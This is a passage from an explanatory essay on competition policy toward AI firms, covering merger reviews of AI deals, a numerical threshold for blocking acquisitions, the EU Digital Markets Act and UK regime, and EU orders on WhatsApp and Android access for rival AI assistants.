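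The enforcers also kept the cases against Meta and Google. The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia began under Biden and has grown to include the purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that in September 2026 Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development.

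Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2026, argues that AI could raise "nearly every classic antitrust issue" at once, and worries about cloud companies that favour their own AI products. The *Financial Times* writer sees AI executives' visits to the White House and the proposals to suspend state AI laws as signs of an "antitrust amnesty". So far, officials have asked many questions but have not gone to court to block a major AI deal since the Arm case, a record that fits neither a crackdown nor an amnesty.

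### Is history repeating itself?

Skrmetti and Frazier, Tennessee's attorney general and a co-author, write that American regulators risk repeating with AI what happened in social media. The comparison with 2010–2014 holds in some respects and fails in others:

| | 2010–2014 | 2023–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official enthusiasm | Washington admired its technology firms | Washington promotes AI firms as a matter of policy |
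| Most common outcome of a review | Clearance | Clearance, or a finding that the deal was not a merger |
| Small targets | Often below the thresholds | Still often below them |
| Form of the deals | Mostly outright purchases | Also minority stakes, cloud contracts and hiring |
| Leading start-ups | Instagram and WhatsApp sold | OpenAI and Anthropic stayed independent |
| The buyers' legal position | Few serious monopoly cases | Google has lost two, and officials are investigating Nvidia |
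| Foreign pressure | Mainly from European regulators | Mainly from Chinese competitors |

The first three rows best support the claim. Officials now recognise the problem of small targets, but in most places the law has not changed enough for them to act on it. The Dutch authority, ACM, wants a power to review deals below its thresholds. Forecasting is no easier. Skrmetti and Frazier compare predicting AI's development to picking the winner of a college basketball tournament fifteen years ahead by watching schoolchildren play.

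Skrmetti and Frazier draw the opposite conclusion from Manne and Auer, who treat uncertainty as a reason for regulators to hold back. If a regulator allows a purchase because nobody can tell how the market will develop, the public bears the risk of a mistake. Skrmetti and Frazier would rather place that risk on the buyer, who knows more about the deal. Their argument does not settle how many good deals an authority should be willing to lose, and they concede that tougher reviews could discourage investment in some start-ups.

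Regulators have clearly scrutinized AI deals more closely than they did the earlier platform deals. In 2012 the FTC closed its Instagram investigation without giving reasons. In 2024 it demanded contracts and internal documents from five companies at once, and the CMA examined partnerships that earlier officials would probably have treated as ordinary investments. Regulators have learned more as a result, but few outcomes have changed. Their defenders can argue that this is what should happen when most deals are harmless, and the strong growth of OpenAI and Anthropic since then supports this view.

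Rivalry with China makes it easier for governments to justify leaving AI deals alone. If leading in AI requires tens of billions of dollars, a government may prefer a few strong companies to many weaker ones. Skrmetti and Frazier worry that national security will push governments to concentrate resources in a few companies, slowing innovation in the long run. But Chinese developers nearly keep up with far less computing power, which weakens the case for size. DeepSeek, for example, was little known before its model drew wide use in early 2025.

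The strongest objection to the comparison is that nobody bought the two companies most likely to challenge the incumbents in AI. The closest equivalents to Instagram in 2012 are smaller companies such as Inflection, Windsurf and Groq, whose teams left for Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. By early December 2026, only the Inflection deal had received a published merger decision on its merits, from the UK.

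## What should governments do differently this time?

People who draw lessons from the platform era give governments four main kinds of advice about AI: stop dominant firms from buying young rivals, set rules in advance for the largest platforms, punish harm only after it is proven, or keep phones, data and computing power open to newcomers. A government can combine these approaches, as the EU already does, but supporters of the different approaches disagree about what went wrong between 2008 and 2015.

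### Stop dominant firms from buying young rivals

An American agency that wants to stop a merger has to persuade a court that the deal would reduce competition. Skrmetti and Frazier suggest reversing this burden for dominant AI firms, so that the buyer would have to show the deal would not harm consumers. They would identify dominant firms by signs such as very large purchases of computing power, an outsized share of AI specialists or far bigger datasets than their competitors have.

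They also suggest that an authority could approve a purchase on condition that the buyer sells the company if the market later becomes too concentrated. The FTC lost its case against Meta because it could not prove a present-day monopoly, whereas under this condition an agency would only need to prove that the agreed event had happened. Choosing the event is harder. Their example is a few firms coming to hold most of the computing power, but five companies already owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A buyer that might have to sell the company would also hesitate to combine it with its own business, which could prevent gains like those Instagram got from Facebook's infrastructure and advertising system.

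*Antitrust delayed is antitrust denied*, a Project Syndicate commentary published in the Oman Observer, argues that judging a deal in advance is difficult but judging it years later is harder, because the court has to imagine a world in which the deal never happened. One determined authority can be enough to stop a worldwide deal, and it doesn't always have to win in court. An inquiry brings delay and uncertainty, and companies may give up, as Nvidia did with Arm and the card company Visa did with Plaid, a start-up that connects apps to bank accounts.

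The best objection is that most purchases are harmless and investors will fund fewer start-ups if the most likely buyers face a presumption against their purchases. Skrmetti and Frazier take this seriously but answer that drug and biotech start-ups attract plenty of money despite closer merger review.

The proposed definition of dominance counts OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside Meta, as established players, so the presumption against acquisitions could stop Google's two strongest challengers from buying what they need to compete with it. The presumption also would not cover hire-and-license deals unless the law treated them as mergers.

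### How likely must the harm be?

The dispute about start-up funding can be put into numbers. Suppose wrongly blocking a deal costs the public *B* and wrongly allowing one costs *H*. Blocking is the better bet when the probability of harm is greater than

*B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 20, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, so an authority should block even a deal with only a 10% chance of doing harm. If blocking deals also scares investors away from start-ups, *B* might be 5. The threshold then rises to 5 ÷ 25, or 20%, and the authority should allow the same deal.

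Many courts ask whether harm is more likely than not, and the EU's highest court adopted that standard for mergers in 2023. A 50% threshold is right only if wrongly clearing a merger does as much damage as wrongly blocking one. For a deal with a 30% chance of harm, the expected loss from clearing it is 0.3 × 20 = 6. The expected loss from blocking it is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, or 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 if investors are nervous. Blocking has the lower expected loss in both cases, but a court applying the 50% standard would let the deal through.

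The formula slightly favours blocking because it ignores the fact that investors lose a possible buyer even when the authority was right to stop the deal. If every block costs 4 in lost funding and a mistaken block costs 1 more, the threshold for blocking is 5 ÷ 21, or about 24%.

All of this depends on numbers that nobody has. The table gives the threshold for other values of *H*:

| | *H* = 2 | *H* = 5 | *H* = 20 | *H* = 100 |
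| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *B* = 1 | 33% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| *B* = 5 | 71% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

*H* is the harder of the two to estimate for any one deal. It includes worse products, higher advertising prices and inventions that nobody made, for as long as the incumbent stays dominant. Instagram's users paid nothing, so no one can measure an overcharge. The harm may have lasted about six years, if TikTok's arrival in the United States in 2018 ended it, or it may be continuing. Even in 2019, Argentesi and colleagues declined to say what an independent Instagram would have become, and officials reviewing an AI start-up have far less evidence.

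The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, argues that the comparison is easy anyway, because breaking up a company that turns out not to be a monopoly just produces a bit more competition, while leaving a real monopoly alone hurts everyone. That treats *B* as close to zero, which ignores what two firms can do better together. But a 50% standard assumes that wrongly blocking a deal is as bad as wrongly clearing one, which is also hard to believe in a market that might tip toward one dominant firm.

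Even a threshold as low as a 5% chance of harm would not justify blocking every acquisition. If one purchase in a hundred would remove a serious rival, the average deal has a 1% chance of harm. An authority would still need some sign that a particular deal was unusual, such as a price far above what the target's revenue could explain, very heavy use of its product, or emails about neutralising a competitor.

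### Set rules in advance

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies with platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission names the gatekeepers and the services covered, and each company then has six months to comply. The Commission does not have to prove that a particular practice did harm. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers: Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, TikTok's owner ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The law covers 23 of their services, and most of the companies had to comply from March 2024.

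Several duties in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) address practices that authorities argued about in the platform era. The large platform companies it designates as gatekeepers must ask users before combining their data across services, as Meta might with WhatsApp and Facebook. They must let people remove pre-installed apps and take their data elsewhere, and WhatsApp must connect with rival messaging services that request it. Gatekeepers must also tell the European Commission about planned acquisitions, but the DMA does not let the Commission block them.

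The Commission's review describes real changes. Alternative app stores, which Apple had never allowed, have opened on iPhones. More than 40 companies have built services on data that users transferred from a gatekeeper. Hotels may offer lower prices on their own websites than on Booking.com, and a small European service called BirdyChat can exchange messages with WhatsApp. The review concludes that the law does not need revising.

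The Commission is judging its own law here after only two years, and its evidence is mostly about new options, with little about how many people use them. Some smaller browsers gained users once phones began to offer a choice of browsers, but Google still handles more than 90% of searches in the EU, according to PPC Land. Compliance has also been slow. By April 2026, two of the seven cases the Commission had opened against gatekeepers for breaking the rules had ended in fines, one had closed after Apple changed its practices, and four were unfinished.

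The British regime leaves more to officials. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA first investigates whether a firm has "strategic market status" in a particular activity, and then writes duties for that firm. In October 2025 it gave this status to Google in search, and to Apple and Google in phone platforms. Firms with the status must report many purchases worth £25 million or more before completing them. The Act also lets the CMA review a purchase by a firm with a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover, even if the target has almost no sales, as long as the target has some link to the UK. This covers some purchases of small start-ups that would previously have escaped review. Because the CMA writes duties only after giving a firm the status, the British system has had less time than the DMA to change how companies behave.

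Neither regime clearly covers stand-alone AI services. In Britain, Google's status covers the AI summaries in its search results, but the CMA left out the Gemini assistant. The DMA likewise covers AI that is part of a listed service. A separate chatbot is covered only if it fits one of the law's categories, and the closest are search engines and "virtual assistants". According to Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*, the DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. Legislators had Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri in mind.

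A chatbot that only answers questions meets half of that definition. ChatGPT now fits it better than before because people can use Booking.com or Spotify inside a conversation and buy goods from Walmart. A personal agent fits almost perfectly. The European Commission will assess whether to treat some AI services as virtual assistants, according to its *DMA Review* page. Open Markets Institute, which wants the law extended to AI and cloud computing, calls the decision not to revise it a missed opportunity.

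In August 2026 the Commission did classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law about risks to users and society. OpenAI must now assess and reduce those risks and pay for independent audits of its search function, which has about 159 million users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The classification doesn't oblige OpenAI to treat competitors fairly, but it does show that the Commission is willing to fit a chatbot into a category that legislators wrote before chatbots were common.

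The best case against such rules comes from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that Manne founded. In *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, ICLE argues that officials who write rules for AI have to predict where the technology is going and how fast, and that if they guess wrong, they may stop companies from trying new designs. ICLE also points out that network effects are weaker for AI models than for social networks, that new developers keep raising money, and that the DMA can bind Google's assistant while leaving a stand-alone rival free, however large it grows.

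The last point is less damaging than it sounds, because Google controls phones and OpenAI does not. Governments can require Google to open Android to other assistants without guessing which assistant will win. The objection is stronger against extending the DMA to stand-alone chatbots now, since officials would have to decide what duties suit a product that is still changing. ICLE concedes that waiting too long also has risks.

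### Meta's terms for rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that connect their software to WhatsApp, banning them from using that connection to offer general-purpose AI assistants from 15 January 2026. People could no longer chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, but Meta's own assistant stayed. Businesses could still use AI to answer their customers.

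Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. As Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes, the authority widened the case and imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply while an inquiry continues. The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 under ordinary competition law, not the DMA. In March 2026 Meta let competitors back into WhatsApp for a fee. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta then offered a free month in May.

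The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as a ban. It gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 9 June 2026). To issue such an order, the Commission must find a likely breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once since the current rules took effect in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

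In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the EU's competition chief explained the urgency of the Commission's order against Meta by saying that slow authorities might in the past have let dominant companies become too entrenched to challenge (Ribera, 2026). She said the order would last until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission issued it less than eight months after Meta's new terms, whereas the FTC took eight years to sue over Instagram.

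Meta answers that the Commission has given some of the world's largest companies free use of a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This has some force, because OpenAI can easily reach people without WhatsApp, but small developers such as Luzia can't, and they lose most from a ban. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's other argument, that the assistants strained its systems. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, its law firm Slaughter and May announced. In 2001 the court suspended another interim order, against the data company IMS Health, so the Commission cannot be sure of winning.

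The order may also discourage new platforms from ever opening their services to others. The Commission stressed that Meta had closed something it had previously opened, and a company that never opens its service runs less risk of such an order.

This case also weakens one argument for setting rules in advance, that ordinary competition law is always too slow. The Commission has had the power to act quickly for more than twenty years but has hardly used it.

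### Wait for proof, then punish

ICLE's chief economist, Brian Albrecht, draws the opposite lesson from Meta's victory over the FTC. In RealClearMarkets' *Let's Learn From Meta's Antitrust Case What Not To Do With AI*, he stresses how quickly TikTok became one of Instagram's main competitors. When researchers paid people to use Facebook less, the participants turned mostly to YouTube, which the FTC had left out of its definition of the market.

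Albrecht expects the same mistake in AI, which is changing even faster. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of start-ups had competing models. If an authority builds a case around what chatbots are "for", few people may still be using the product it describes by the time of the trial. Albrecht wants enforcers to rely on evidence of what people do when their options change.

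Waiting for that kind of evidence would prevent some mistakes. A government that had acted on fears about Microsoft's MSN in the 1990s would have spent years restraining a product that failed anyway.

But if markets move faster than enforcers, a promise to punish harm later does little to deter it, because under the ruling for Meta a company that has lost its monopoly by then keeps everything it earned. In *Too little, too late*, Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former communications regulator, similarly argue that after-the-fact enforcement cannot keep pace with technology markets.

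Waiting can work only if the penalty is large enough to deter companies in advance. If a company gains $10 billion from an illegal purchase and has a one-in-four chance of losing in court, only a penalty above $40 billion makes the purchase unattractive. The remedies in the Google cases took none of the company's past profits. Supporters of waiting would need to accept much tougher punishments, and courts willing to judge a purchase by the market as it was when the purchase was made.

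The American Prospect also objects to treating TikTok as proof that Meta's position did little harm. Monopolists often become wasteful and slow, so a rival may eventually beat them, but their customers are worse off until then. The Project Syndicate commentary notes that TikTok's owner spent so heavily on attracting users that it became one of the largest buyers of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which few start-ups could do. Facebook was also already free, so it could not undercut TikTok on price. AI companies charge for their best models, so an incumbent with other income could undercut a newcomer by offering its models for free.

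### Keep phones, data and computing open

A government might worry less about who buys whom if newcomers could always reach customers. The economist Fiona Scott Morton, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, applies this idea to AI assistants on phones. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has lost them. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, describes four things an assistant needs from a phone, and how Google has kept the best version of each for its own services on Android:

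- **A way to start it.** Holding down the home button opens Google's tools, which can see what is on the screen. The phrase "Hey Google" works at any time because Google uses a low-power part of the phone's hardware that it has closed to others.
- **Knowledge of what the user is doing.** Only one assistant at a time can search the data that apps store on the phone.
- **Permission to act.** Gemini can carry out tasks inside other apps, through channels that other assistants cannot use.
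- **Processing power.** Google reserves the AI model built into the phone for its own services.

She sees this as a repeat of what Google did in search, where it paid to be the default search engine until it received almost every query made on a phone. She thinks acting before the market tips would cost far less than another decade of lawsuits.

The Commission has accepted much of this argument. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google, under the DMA, to give other assistants equal access to these features (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). People should be able to call up their preferred assistant by voice and ask it to book a taxi through another app. A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web, at a price set by a formula. Google must start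 sharing the data in January 2027, and users should notice the Android changes from July 2027.

The final Android order is softer than the draft that Scott Morton praised. The draft set January 2027 as the deadline for most features. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the final version also lets Google run a certification scheme for five features, which gives it some control over its competitors. The order does not apply to iPhones, but Apple has agreed to use Google's Gemini models, so Scott Morton wants the Commission to monitor that partnership too.

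The obvious objection is security, because an assistant that reads a person's email, watches the screen and acts inside other apps could do far more damage than a bad search engine. Somebody has to check which assistants are safe, and Google knows Android best. Scott Morton's worry is also reasonable, because platforms have weakened earlier remedies by adding warnings and extra steps to the alternatives. An independent body could certify assistants, but it would have to learn Android first.

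Another objection is that people may not want the choice. The Commission considered making social networks connect with one another, as messaging services now must, and decided it was too early. A study it had commissioned found that this would be technically harder than for messaging and that few users or businesses wanted it. Google's share of European searches also suggests that people may not use the choice they are given. Equal access helps only if the competing product is good enough for people to switch, though several AI assistants probably are.

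Personal agents create a portability problem that the platform era did not have. A person who switches agents has to start again unless what the old one learned can be transferred. The DMA gives people a right to move their data out of gatekeepers' services, but that right doesn't cover agents made by companies that aren't gatekeepers.

Limits on exclusive defaults are further along in the United States, but the court order in the Google search case still lets Google pay to be the default, so a newcomer has to outbid one of the richest companies in the world.

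Some governments also provide computing power themselves. In January 2024 the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The task force that designed it had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, about a twentieth of what OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026. Public computing on that scale can help universities and small companies adapt open models, but it cannot create a competitor to the leading developers. Governments that buy Nvidia's chips for it also add to the dependence on one supplier.

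### Where the four camps disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust officials or large companies. But each camp also relies on claims that people can check against the platform era:

| Question | Who needs the answer to be yes | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can officials recognise a future rival early? | Those who would block purchases | Sometimes. Figures on Instagram's heavy use were available, but experts misjudged iAd and Nokia |
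| Do rules still fit after the technology changes? | Those who want rules in advance | A 2012 rule on phone defaults would have stayed useful. One that protected shopping sites from Google would have mattered less as Amazon grew |
| Do markets correct themselves soon? | Those who would wait | Partly, in social networking, about six years after the Instagram deal. Not in search or phone operating systems |
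| Can courts repair the damage later? | Those who would wait | Courts found two Google monopolies but ordered no sale |
| Do people switch if rivals get equal access? | Those who want openness | Many used Bing on Windows phones, where it was the default, but most owners of Windows PCs chose Google |

The table leaves out how blocking purchases would affect start-ups because authorities blocked none of the large platforms' purchases from 2008 to 2015. Nobody could see whether investors would have stayed away from start-ups as a result.

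Two later deals fell through without ruining the company that was for sale. Visa had agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion, but the Justice Department sued in November 2020 and the companies gave up the deal in January 2021. Three months later, investors valued Plaid at $13.4 billion. Its value has since fallen, but in 2025 it was still above Visa's price. Nvidia offered $40 billion for Arm, which was worth about $54 billion when it listed its shares in 2023. But investors were generous to technology firms for much of that time, and both companies already had paying customers. A start-up with no revenue, whose founders had counted on selling to Google, would probably find it much harder to recover from losing its buyer.
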